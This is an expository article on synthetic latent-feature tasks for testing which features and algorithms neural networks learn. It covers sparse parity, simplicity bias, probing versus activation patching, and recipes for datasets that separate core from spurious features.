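# Synthetic latent-feature tasks for testing which mechanisms language models use

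## What a latent-feature task is and what it can tell apart

A latent-feature task is an artificial dataset for training neural networks, in which the experimenter computes every correct answer from hidden variables chosen beforehand. Researchers use these tasks to find out how a network arrives at its answers. Accuracy alone is not enough to determine this, because two networks that work differently can score equally well on data like their training data and then give different answers when the inputs change.

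Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly while computing different functions. Suppose the training set consists of the four-bit strings 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111, and the correct answer is 0 for the first four and 1 for the rest. One network might learn to copy the first bit. Another might count the ones among the last three bits and output 1 when the count is odd. Both get all eight strings right, because in each string the first bit is 1 exactly when the other three bits contain an odd number of ones. But on 1000, the copying network outputs 1 and the counting network outputs 0. They disagree on all eight strings missing from the training set, so if counting was the intended rule, the copying network's accuracy falls from 100% on the training strings to 0% on the unseen ones. These are two of the 2⁸ = 256 functions that fit the training data, since the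 output for each of the eight unseen strings can be either 0 or 1.

Real networks do split up like this. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket come before its partner. The two rules agree on all of the million training strings, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. On strings such as )()( , where the counts match but the nesting fails, one cluster of networks followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A third, smaller cluster classified strings by their first symbol alone. That shortcut gets half of the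 invalid training strings wrong, so these networks cannot have relied on it for strings like those in training.

The effect also occurs outside bracket tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT on the same English data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But when the test swapped subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

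### Inputs, latent features and labels

The input is what the network receives, and the label is the answer it should give. A latent feature is a hidden variable, computed from the input by a rule the experimenter chose, that helps determine the label or the next token. In the four-bit example, the first bit and the odd-or-even count are both latent features. Some experimenters instead draw the hidden variable first and generate the input from it. In one set-up in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the latent feature is the bias of a six-sided die, and the network receives only a series of rolls.

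Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, uses the word "feature" in a second sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a geometric structure in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A latent feature, by contrast, belongs to the data and exists whether or not any network represents it.

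A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single bits, and turns each into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and the multi-layer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. A language model then gives a probability for each possible next token. A task on bits fits this format easily. For example, *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) appends the label to the input bits, so the answer is one more token in the sequence.

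Training sets the network's weights by gradient descent, which measures the error on a batch of examples, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times. It never refers to the experimenter's rule. Any weights that give the right answers will do, so all 256 functions above are possible outcomes.

These outcomes are not equally likely, because trained networks tend to settle on simpler functions among those that fit the data. This tendency is called simplicity bias. There is no settled definition of "simple". *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects half a dozen, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the function, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. For transformers on bit strings, a common measure is sensitivity, the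 expected number of single-bit flips that change a function's output on a random input. Copying the first bit has sensitivity 1, since only flipping that bit changes the output, while the count over three bits has sensitivity 3. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reviews and extends earlier experiments which found that transformers are more biased towards low-sensitivity functions than older recurrent networks are. This evidence suggests that a transformer is more likely to learn the copying rule.

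The most common latent feature in this literature is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd, which researchers usually write as 1. Changing the last bit gives 1010, whose parity is even, or 0. Flipping any other single bit would also have reversed the parity. Knowing only three of the four bits therefore leaves the parity undetermined, which is a large part of why parity is hard for networks to learn.

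### Two senses of "mechanism"

A model's "mechanism" can mean either of two things. The feature-level mechanism is the set of latent features that the output depends on, such as the first bit or the parity of the other three. The algorithm-level mechanism is the sequence of internal steps the model uses to compute its output.

Different algorithms can compute the same feature. For example, one way to find the parity of 1011 is to go from left to right and keep a running result, which is 1 after the first bit, then 1, 0 and finally 1. Another is to work in pairs: 1 and 0 give 1, 1 and 1 give 0, and combining those two results gives 1. Both algorithms depend on all four bits and return the same answer for all sixteen possible strings. A researcher can therefore tell from outputs which feature a model uses, provided the test includes strings on which the candidate features disagree, but outputs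 on four-bit strings can't distinguish the two algorithms. That requires looking inside the network or finding inputs, such as longer strings, on which an imperfect version of one algorithm fails.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a case of this kind in trained transformers. The models had to predict the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, and they consistently learned one of two algorithms. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements into increasingly large groups. The second works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible final orders, and then uses grouping to settle the rest. Which one a model learned depended largely on chance. The choice sometimes mattered a good deal on long sequences, because the models had trouble implementing the second algorithm robustly.

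### Information that is present and information in use

Researchers mostly use two tools to examine a model's internals. One is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that they train to read a variable from the model's activations while the model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the variable, but this doesn't show that the rest of the model uses it.

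A probe can find features that a network doesn't use, even in an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures of a large letter made up of many copies of a small one. Their probes of the last convolutional layer of an image network with random weights identified each letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. The network had not been trained on any task, so it could not have been using either letter to perform one. In the four-bit example, a probe could perfectly recover the parity of the last three bits from the copying network on the training strings, but only because the first bit always equals that parity there.

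Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher saves some of the model's activations on one input, then writes them over the corresponding activations during a run on another input to see whether the output changes. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the four-bit example, one could save the activations for the first bit of 0000 and insert them into a run on 1000 before any layer has mixed the positions. The copying network's output would switch from 1 to 0, while the counting network's would stay at 0.

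Studies that apply both kinds of test often get different answers from them:

- *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a language model had picked the wrong value from several candidates. A probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time.
- In a vision transformer that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found final-layer activations from which a probe could read the count although patching them no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers patching changed the answer where probes found little.
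- *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) removed the directions that probes had picked out in a model for Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. The damage was about what removing random directions caused.

Patching also has limits. A changed output shows that the overwritten activations mattered, but they may have carried an intermediate signal rather than the variable the researcher had in mind. An unchanged output is even weaker evidence. When Li and colleagues used a related intervention on their bracket networks, forcing attention to spread evenly over the sequence, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings changed substantially. They also found a type of attention pattern that was a good predictor of the nesting rule across the population of networks, but removing it made the networks follow nesting more closely, so it was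 not part of how they implemented the rule.

A correlated trace may be enough if the aim is only to forecast behaviour, but causal evidence generally seems to predict behaviour better. Across five tasks, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features which contribute causally to a model's output predicted its correctness more reliably than other features, especially after a shift in the inputs.

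### Why the hidden variables have to be known

All of these tests start from a list of candidate features, but nobody can write a complete list for natural text. The test set that exposed the differences between the copies of BERT targets three shortcuts its designers had thought of, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. If a model used a fourth shortcut, its score on that test would not reveal it. Hermann and Lampinen also note that experimenters cannot directly control how features relate to labels in naturalistic datasets.

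Synthetic tasks can also test whether the analysis methods themselves work. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, observe that researchers often judge a method by whether its conclusions match their intuitions, which are unreliable when both the model and the language are complex. They therefore used a small language of arithmetic modulo 10, with expressions like ((6+2)−(3+7)), which equals 8. They trained one network to predict an expression's value and another to predict only how deeply its brackets nest. They knew in advance that the second network could ignore the digits, so they could check whether their method described each network correctly. Similarly, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) generates English sentences from a grammar so that every sentence has exact labels for four concepts. The resulting text is much less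 varied than the text interpretability methods normally face, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Planting the features does not guarantee a complete list of them either. Li and colleagues built the training set in the bracket experiment around two rules, and the first-symbol rule was not one of them. Because the inputs were so simple, they could recognise this third rule from the networks' answers and calculate exactly how often it would fail on the training data. Making the same discovery in a web-scale corpus would take a lot of luck.

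### From artificial grammars to Boolean features

The method has roots in psychology. From the late 1950s, George Miller and later Arthur Reber had people memorise letter strings that followed a made-up grammar. Reber's subjects could then tell at better than chance whether new strings followed the grammar, without being able to state its rules. The use of parity has a separate origin in *Perceptrons* (1969), where Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that an early type of neural network could not compute the parity of its whole input if each unit received only a limited part of it.

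Chrupała and Alishahi trace the use of synthetic languages in neural-network research to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1990 and by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. By 2018 several groups were training recurrent networks on bracket languages, and Sennhauser and Berwick reported that their networks learned the task but failed on longer sentences. These studies mostly tested whether a network could learn a given rule. Other work that year tested which of two rules a network would learn when the data fit both. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of six network types on an ambiguous synthetic dataset, and in some types, some copies followed one rule and some followed the other.

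Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, applied this kind of control to text closer to real language. They rewrote a corpus of English so that one property changed at a time. When they varied word order, their networks predicted whether a verb's subject was singular or plural with 95.4% accuracy in subject-verb-object order and 90.6% when the verb came last. They then removed every sentence with a direct object from the training data. The remaining sentences fitted two rules equally well, either that the subject is the first main element of the clause or that it is the last one before the verb.

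Tasks can also be built from Boolean features, which are functions of bits, so that they contain no language but the experimenter still controls the features. Hermann and Lampinen used 32-bit inputs. The first half carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half carried one that requires an exclusive-or, the parity of two bits. They could set how often each feature agreed with the label separately. Paren's version from October 2026 allows any number of features in one input. Each feature is the parity of about half the bits in its own block, and the experimenter chooses the block's length and how often the feature gives the wrong label.

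## Choosing features of known difficulty, with parity as the main case

To test whether a network prefers easy features to hard ones, an experimenter has to know beforehand which features are hard. Otherwise the only evidence that a feature is hard is that the network avoided it, and the experiment can't explain why. Parity is the usual hard feature because its difficulty depends mainly on the number of bits it is computed from, and because there is a fairly precise theory of why gradient descent has trouble learning it.

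The standard version is sparse parity. An (n,k) parity is the parity of k fixed positions in an n-bit input. The network receives random n-bit strings with their correct labels, and nothing in the data marks the k positions that matter.

### Why parity gives no early signal

Suppose n = 50 and the label is the parity of bits 4, 17 and 32. A learner that has found only bits 4 and 17 does no better than chance, because the parity of those two bits matches the label only when bit 32 is 0, which is exactly half the time. A guess with two correct positions and one wrong one is also right half the time. Only the parity of the exact set beats chance, and it is always right.

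If each 0 is written as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity of several bits is their product. The correlation between two such functions is the average of their product over all inputs. For the label x₄x₁₇x₃₂ and the guess x₄x₁₇, that product is x₄²x₁₇²x₃₂. The squares equal 1, which leaves x₃₂, and its average is 0. For any two different sets of positions, at least one bit is left over, so the correlation is 0. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the accuracy of a wrong guess therefore gives no information about which of its positions are correct.

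Yet a small number of examples contains enough information to identify the right three positions. There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, so identifying the right set takes log₂ 19,600, or about 14.3 bits. Each label supplies at most one bit, so a learner needs at least 15 examples. In practice 25 are nearly always enough, because each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets, leaving an expected 0.0006 wrong sets after 25 examples. A computer could find the right set by checking all 19,600. It could also use Gaussian elimination, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2. For n positions, this takes roughly n examples and n³ operations.

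Gradient descent can't easily do either, because it works with averages over examples. In 1998 Michael Kearns studied learners that use only approximate averages over the data, never single examples. Each request for an average is called a statistical query. If the error in the averages has a constant size, any such learner needs at least on the order of nᵏ queries to learn sparse parity. Ignoring constant factors, for n = 50 that is 125,000 queries at k = 3, 6.25 million at k = 4 and over 300 million at k = 5.

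The bound follows from the candidate parities being uncorrelated with each other. If a query takes values between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all 19,600 candidates add up to at most 1. The mean squared correlation is then at most 1/19,600, so a typical correlation is at most 1/140, or about 0.007. An average over fewer than about 20,000 examples has enough random error to hide an effect that small.

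Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain why this argument doesn't quite fit real training. It allows the errors in the answers to be adversarial, whereas the noise in gradient descent is random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, not that a particular one, such as the parity of all n bits, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir filled part of this gap. They proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained by gradient descent with random noise, learning any fixed k-bit parity takes a number of steps exponential in k, provided k is large enough. Such a network needs only k + 1 hidden units to express the parity. With typical settings, k must be in the hundreds, and the proof uses a simplified loss, so the result supports the practical experience with smaller parities but doesn't fully explain it. No such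 theorem could cover every network, because gradient descent on a sufficiently contrived architecture can be made to carry out Gaussian elimination.

### Networks that learn sparse parity anyway

Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary networks can learn small sparse parities in a number of steps close to the theoretical minimum. They tested two-layer perceptrons between 10 and 1,000 units wide, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped responses, a simplified transformer, and a network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Given a suitable learning rate, each design reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs for every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. The transformer was less robust and needed batches of at least 16 examples.

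In almost all of these networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose abruptly. Three results suggest that the networks were not simply searching at random until they found the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network received. Finally, widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain point, though a wider random search should keep getting faster.

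The gradient slightly favours the correct positions from the start. Consider a unit with all weights equal to 1 that is active when the sum of its inputs is positive. The gradient for weight i is, up to its sign, the average of the label times xᵢ over the inputs that activate the unit. If position i belongs to the parity, xᵢ cancels one factor of the label and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits; otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The unit's on-or-off state is a majority vote over the input, and majority correlates more strongly with small parities than with large ones. For a four-bit parity in a 51-bit input, the gradient has size 0.0011 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap.

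A gap of 0.001 is too small to see in the accuracy, but training amplifies it. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while accuracy was still flat, and this measure distinguished a network learning a parity from one training on noise. An experimenter who stopped during the plateau would wrongly conclude that the network could not learn the feature.

These results covered small problems, and on larger inputs the number of steps grew faster than the initial trend. The accompanying proof for standard perceptrons also required very large batches and specially chosen starting weights. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) later proved that a two-layer network can reach the nᵏ limit, apart from logarithmic factors, if each update uses only the sign of the gradient. The lower bound is therefore close to the amount of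 computation that learners of this type need.

Parity can be hard to learn even when training has no dead ends. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped network that can represent the parity of all n bits and proves that its loss has no spurious local minima. A downhill path always exists from a half-learned state, but every such path has order at least n/2, so it starts out almost perfectly flat.

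All of this assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely in every input position. If each bit is instead 0 with probability 75%, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label of a three-bit parity rises from 0 to 0.19, while for an irrelevant bit it stays at 0. A learner can then find the hidden positions one at a time. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) proves that with imbalanced bits a one-layer transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update. A small mistake in the random number generator could therefore make a hard feature easy to learn.

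### How intermediate steps make parity learnable

Parity also becomes much easier to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) splits a k-bit parity into a tree of two-bit parities. The chain contains each intermediate result of the pairwise method described in the previous section. When n = 50, a learner without the chain must find the right set of four positions among 230,300. With the chain, it only has to find the right pair among at most 1,326 at each step, and each step has its own label.

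Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in one gradient update if training supplies the correct earlier steps each time. They also proved that, without intermediate labels, any comparable learner using approximate gradients remains stuck after a polynomial number of updates. Their transformer is heavily simplified, with attention that depends only on position and a fixed rule for combining two bits, so the first result does not predict how quickly a standard model would learn. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) found a similar contrast in their upper bound on test error for parity, which grows linearly with input length when the steps are written out and exponentially when they are not.

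The proportion of worked examples matters too. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to give the parity of all 50 bits in an input. Some training sequences were worked examples that listed the running parity after every bit, while the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the task perfectly when 75% of the sequences were worked examples. With only 25%, models that always chose the most likely next token were still at chance after 12.8 million training sequences.

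The threshold was about one third, which matches a short calculation. Let p be the share of long sequences, and consider a model that has learned the long format but can only guess in the short one. Its most likely first token is the first running parity, which is simply the first bit. The probability that the sequence ends there is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is more than one half when p is below one third. Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model then stops after one token and is right half the time. At p = 0.25 the trained model had learned the parity, but this showed only when its output was sampled at random and happened to be long. A short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy from chance to 100% and lengthened the typical answer from one token to 50.

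A model can learn parity from worked examples and then compute it without writing out the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blank out one level of the parity tree at each stage of training, starting from the bottom. For k = 8 this takes three stages, after which three layers compute the three levels in a single pass. The number of examples stays polynomial in n. The proof depends on a custom attention mask and other changes to the architecture, though experiments with multi-layer transformers agreed with it.

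The shortcut can hurt generalization. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed written steps from transformers that tracked a changing state for up to 25 steps, and accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as more steps were removed. Reporting that a model learned a parity is therefore not enough in an experiment on mechanisms, because the training labels can determine both whether the model learns the feature and how well the resulting computation works on new inputs.

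### Other features and what they are good for

Parity is an extreme case, since it offers no partial credit at all, and many questions call for something else.

| Feature | What determines the answer | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | Parity of k hidden positions | Can a network find a feature that gives no partial credit? |
| Staircase | Nested parities, each adding a bit | Do easy parts help a network learn hard ones? |
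| Majority | Whether most bits are 1 | Can it pool weak evidence from many positions? |
| Random junta | A random lookup table over k hidden positions | Does a finding about parity hold for other sparse rules? |
| Permutation product | The result of a series of rearrangements | Which algorithm tracks a changing state? |
| Hidden Markov chain | A hidden state that changes at random and produces tokens | Does a model keep track of probabilities? |
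| Grammar | Nested structure, such as matched brackets | Does a model follow the structure or a surface shortcut? |

Staircase functions are the most useful companion to parity because they can use the same bits and still be far easier to learn. With bits written as ±1, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) compares the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ with the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. Gradient descent can find x₁ from the staircase's first term, which makes x₂ easier to find, and so on. Learning takes about n steps for the staircase and n³ for the parity, or 50 and 125,000 steps when n = 50, again ignoring constants.

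Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call the leap. It is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the function's terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity. They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about n^(L−1) steps to learn, with a minimum of about n, and prove a version for a restricted class of functions and two-layer networks. In one run on 100-bit inputs, with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, the error fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them.

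A staircase takes several numerical values, so it must be converted into a yes-or-no label for classification. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) do this in *Complexity Matters* by checking whether the sum is at least zero. In the three-bit version, the first bit alone matches the label on 75% of inputs. They also argue that staircases give learning curves closer to those of real datasets than parity does.

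Random juntas can be used to check whether a result is specific to parity. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its input bits, and a random one is made by filling in its truth table with coin tosses. Most are easier than parity because their relevant bits usually correlate individually with the output. With four relevant bits, a given one has zero correlation with the output in only about 20% of random tables.

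For questions about sequences, parity is the simplest of a family of tasks. Running parity is a counter that returns to 0 after 1. Counters modulo 7 and products of permutations work the same way but have more states. Difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of states. In the 2026 experiments on removing written steps, counters with a prime number of states were the hardest for transformers to internalise.

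In a hidden Markov chain, each hidden state produces visible tokens with its own probabilities, and the chain then moves to another state at random. The experimenter can use Bayes' rule to calculate the best possible prediction for every next token, so the test covers the model's probabilities as well as its top choice. Grammars are closest to language, but they allow more unplanned shortcuts, as the bracket networks in the previous section showed.

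### Measures of difficulty and where they disagree

The simplest measure of a feature's difficulty is the number of bits it depends on. Another measure is its degree. Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, and its degree is the size of the largest parity in that sum. For example, the majority of three bits equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), so it has degree 3, the same as a three-bit parity.

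Sensitivity, which counts the bit flips that change the output, gives a different ranking:

- A copied bit has sensitivity 1 and a k-bit parity has sensitivity k. According to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), k is the highest value any function of k bits can have.
- For the majority of three bits, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six strings have sensitivity 2, which gives an average of 12/8 = 1.5.
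- For the majority of 51 bits, a flip matters only when the vote is 26 to 25. This is the case for 22% of strings, and in those strings any of the 26 bits on the winning side can change the result. The average is 0.22 × 26, or about 5.7.

Description length, the length of the shortest program that computes a feature, is harder to measure because it depends on the programming language. A rough substitute is the number of bits needed to specify the relevant positions once the type of rule is known. The table compares these measures for 51-bit inputs. Its last column gives the best match between any single bit and the label, which indicates whether gradient descent can easily make early progress.

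| Feature | Bits used | Degree | Sensitivity | Bits to name positions | Best single-bit match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 100% |
| Three-bit parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14.3 | 50% |
| Three-bit staircase | 3 | 3 | 2 | 16.9 | 75% |
| Majority of all bits | 51 | 51 | 5.7 | 0 | 55.6% |
| Parity of all bits | 51 | 51 | 51 | 0 | 50% |

The parity of all 51 bits is among the simplest features in the table by description length, because its description doesn't have to list any positions. It is the hardest possible feature by sensitivity, which matches how hard it is to learn in training. Degree and the number of bits predict difficulty no better than description length does, because they give majority and full parity the same score. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers learned majority and extended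 it to longer inputs, but failed to fit even their training data on parity.

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what is easy for transformers, and the theories disagree about parity and majority. Theories in which each attention head attends to exactly one position imply that both are hard. One based on how much information must pass from earlier tokens to later ones predicts that parity is easy and majority is hard, the reverse of what happened in training. Most of the seven theories concern what a transformer can express with the right weights. Only sensitivity concerns what a transformer learns in training, and it is popular as a measure partly because transformers tend to learn low-sensitivity functions.

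But average sensitivity also misses some differences in difficulty. The majority of 51 bits scores 5.7 and a six-bit parity scores 6, so the two look about equally hard. Yet every bit of the majority correlates slightly with the label, while no single bit of the parity does, and the parity has an nᵏ bound of about 18 billion queries. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, suggest looking at the whole distribution of sensitivity over inputs instead. The 51-bit majority has sensitivity 0 on 78% of strings, whereas a parity never has sensitivity 0.

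Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings once inputs are long enough. Such a transformer almost surely does not compute even the function that copies the first bit, because that function has sensitivity 1 on every string. But the theorem concerns a single set of weights that must handle inputs of every length with a fixed margin of confidence. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) notes that transformers learn functions of a few bits well at the lengths experimenters normally use. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to treat a one-bit feature as hard in a 50-bit dataset.

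Some of these measures are more closely related than they appear in the table. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes degree as roughly approximating description length, if a parity over k bits counts as a code of length k. Paren expects the rival definitions of simplicity to agree for most features outside carefully constructed examples. Parity, majority and staircases are such examples, so researchers who use them in an experiment have to state which measure they rely on.

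Time to learn is the most direct measure of difficulty, and Qiu and colleagues define complexity this way. The experimenter trains the network on one feature alone and counts the steps until it succeeds. The count reflects the architecture, the learning rate, the balance of the input bits and any intermediate labels, all of which can change a feature's difficulty, but this also makes it specific to one set-up. For a pretrained model, it also depends on what earlier training has made easy to extract. The count can't explain why a feature is hard. It is safest to pair it with a property fixed by the data, such as k for parities in inputs of the same length, and to check that the two measures rank the features in the same order before putting the features in competition.

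## Building the dataset and the test that separates the features

Testing which of two features a model uses requires training data on which both usually predict the label correctly and test data on which they disagree. The core feature fully determines the label. The spurious feature agrees with the label on most training examples but is not used to compute it. For example, the core feature could be the parity of ten bits and the spurious feature the parity of four other bits, with the two agreeing on 90% of training examples.

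### The recipe

With 20-bit inputs, the experimenter can build this dataset as follows:

1. Assign the positions. Bits 1–10 carry the core parity, bits 11–14 carry the spurious parity, and bits 15–20 are filler.
2. Toss a fair coin for the core value, 0 or 1.
3. Set the spurious value equal to the core value with probability 0.9, and to its opposite otherwise.
4. Render both values as bits. Fill positions 1–9 at random and choose bit 10 so that the block has the right parity. Do the same with positions 11–13 and bit 14, then fill the last six positions at random.
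5. Attach the core value as the label.
6. Make separate test sets with other agreement rates, using core patterns kept out of training.

Suppose the coin gives 1 and the spurious value matches it. One possible string is 1011001010 0111 010010, where the spaces only mark the blocks. The first block has five ones and the second has three, so both parities are 1. Changing the last bit of the second block gives 1011001010 0110 010010. The label is still 1, but the spurious parity is now 0.

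This produces the same distribution as the mixing scheme of Qiu and colleagues. With probability 0.9, they draw a string on which the features agree, and otherwise they draw one on which the features disagree. They also prove that the mixing creates no accidental clues. With bits written as ±1, the label's correlation with the product of the ten core bits is 1, and its correlation with the product of the four spurious bits is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Its correlation with the product of any other set of bits is 0.

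The latent values can also determine properties of sentences. In one grammar from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), the core feature is whether the word "ever" is grammatical where it appears, and the spurious feature is whether the sentence contains a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the negation, so its label is "ungrammatical".

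### Predictivity and the four partitions

The predictivity of a feature is the share of examples on which it agrees with the label. In the example, it is 100% for the core parity and 90% for the spurious parity. It depends on the dataset as well as the feature, so an experimenter can lower the spurious parity's predictivity to 50% by making it agree with the label on half the examples. In small samples, the actual predictivity can also differ from the intended value. With 300 training examples, a feature designed to agree 90% of the time will typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points, so it is worth counting the agreements in the data.

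Two binary features divide the examples into four partitions. A feature is present when its value is 1.

| Partition | Core value (label) | Spurious value | Share of training data | Core rule | Spurious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 45% | right | right |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 45% | right | right |
| Core only | 1 | 0 | 5% | right | wrong |
| Spurious only | 0 | 1 | 5% | right | wrong |

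The core-only and spurious-only examples make up the conflict set, on which the two features predict different labels. A network that computes the core parity scores 100% on any test. One that computes the spurious parity scores 90% on data like the training set, 50% on a balanced test where all four partitions are the same size, and 0% on the conflict set.

The balanced test is more common than the conflict set, and some experimenters get the same effect by removing the shortcut. *SynIB* (2026), for instance, uses "Spurious XOR", in which the label is the parity of two hidden bits. The training inputs also contain a shortcut of adjustable strength, which the test inputs lack. A network that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 50% on this test, but so would a network that had learned nothing. The conflict set distinguishes the two, because only a network that follows the shortcut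 scores well below chance on it.

### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose the features agree on 90% of the training examples and conflict on the other 10%. If a network reaches 95% accuracy and is right whenever the features agree, then 5 of those 95 percentage points come from the conflict examples. It therefore gets half of the conflict examples right, which is chance accuracy on the only examples that distinguish the two features.

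If the features agree on 90% of the training examples and the network's training accuracy is 95%, then 0.9a + 0.1c = 0.95, where a is the accuracy on examples where the features agree and c is the accuracy where they conflict. c can be anywhere from 50% (when a is 100%) to 100% (when a is 94.4%). The experimenter therefore can't tell from the training accuracy which feature the network uses, and has to measure c directly.

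Even c can mislead if the experimenter reports only the average. A network that outputs 1 whenever at least one of the two parities is 1 gets every core-only example right and every spurious-only example wrong, so it averages 50% on the conflict set and 95% in training. A network that guesses at random on the conflict set has the same two scores, and so does one that outputs 1 only when both parities are 1. Reporting accuracy separately for the two halves of the conflict set distinguishes all three.

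Lovering and colleagues note that examples with only the core feature are often hard to generate in natural language, so the test sets for their English tasks leave out such examples.

### Label noise and feature noise

Many experiments add noise, and the two common types have very different effects on which rule is best. Label noise flips the answer and leaves the input unchanged. If it flips 5% of the labels in the example, the core rule scores 95% on the noisy data and the spurious rule scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. The core rule is still the best one, and it still scores 100% on a test with clean labels.

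Feature noise flips input bits after the experimenter has computed the answer, without changing the answer. The parity of k bits stays the same only if an even number of them flip. If each bit flips with probability p, *Trapped by simplicity* gives the probability of this as (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ)/2, so noise changes longer parities more often. At p = 5%, the core parity of the noisy bits matches the label 67.4% of the time. The spurious parity matches it 76.2% of the time because it uses only four bits.

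The spurious rule is now the better one. The two rules are equally accurate when about 1.8% of bits flip. Above that rate, a network that follows the spurious parity is making the best possible use of its training data, but it would still score 0% on a clean conflict set. An experimenter who didn't do this calculation could easily mistake a correct response to noise for a preference for simple functions.

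Feature noise can change the best rule even when there is no competing feature. For example, a label might be 1 only when three bits are all 1. If each bit flips with probability 25%, a noisy 111 came from a clean 111 only 42% of the time, so the best guess is 0 for every string. But when parity, or majority over an odd number of bits, is the only feature, it remains the best predictor of its own label from noisy inputs. *Trapped by simplicity* finds that for randomly chosen functions, the best rule under noise usually differs from the original function and has lower sensitivity.

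Paren avoids the dependence on length by flipping exactly one relevant bit in a chosen share of examples. For a single parity, this gives the same distribution as label noise at that rate. When the input contains several parities, the experimenter can separately set how predictive each one is, whatever its length.

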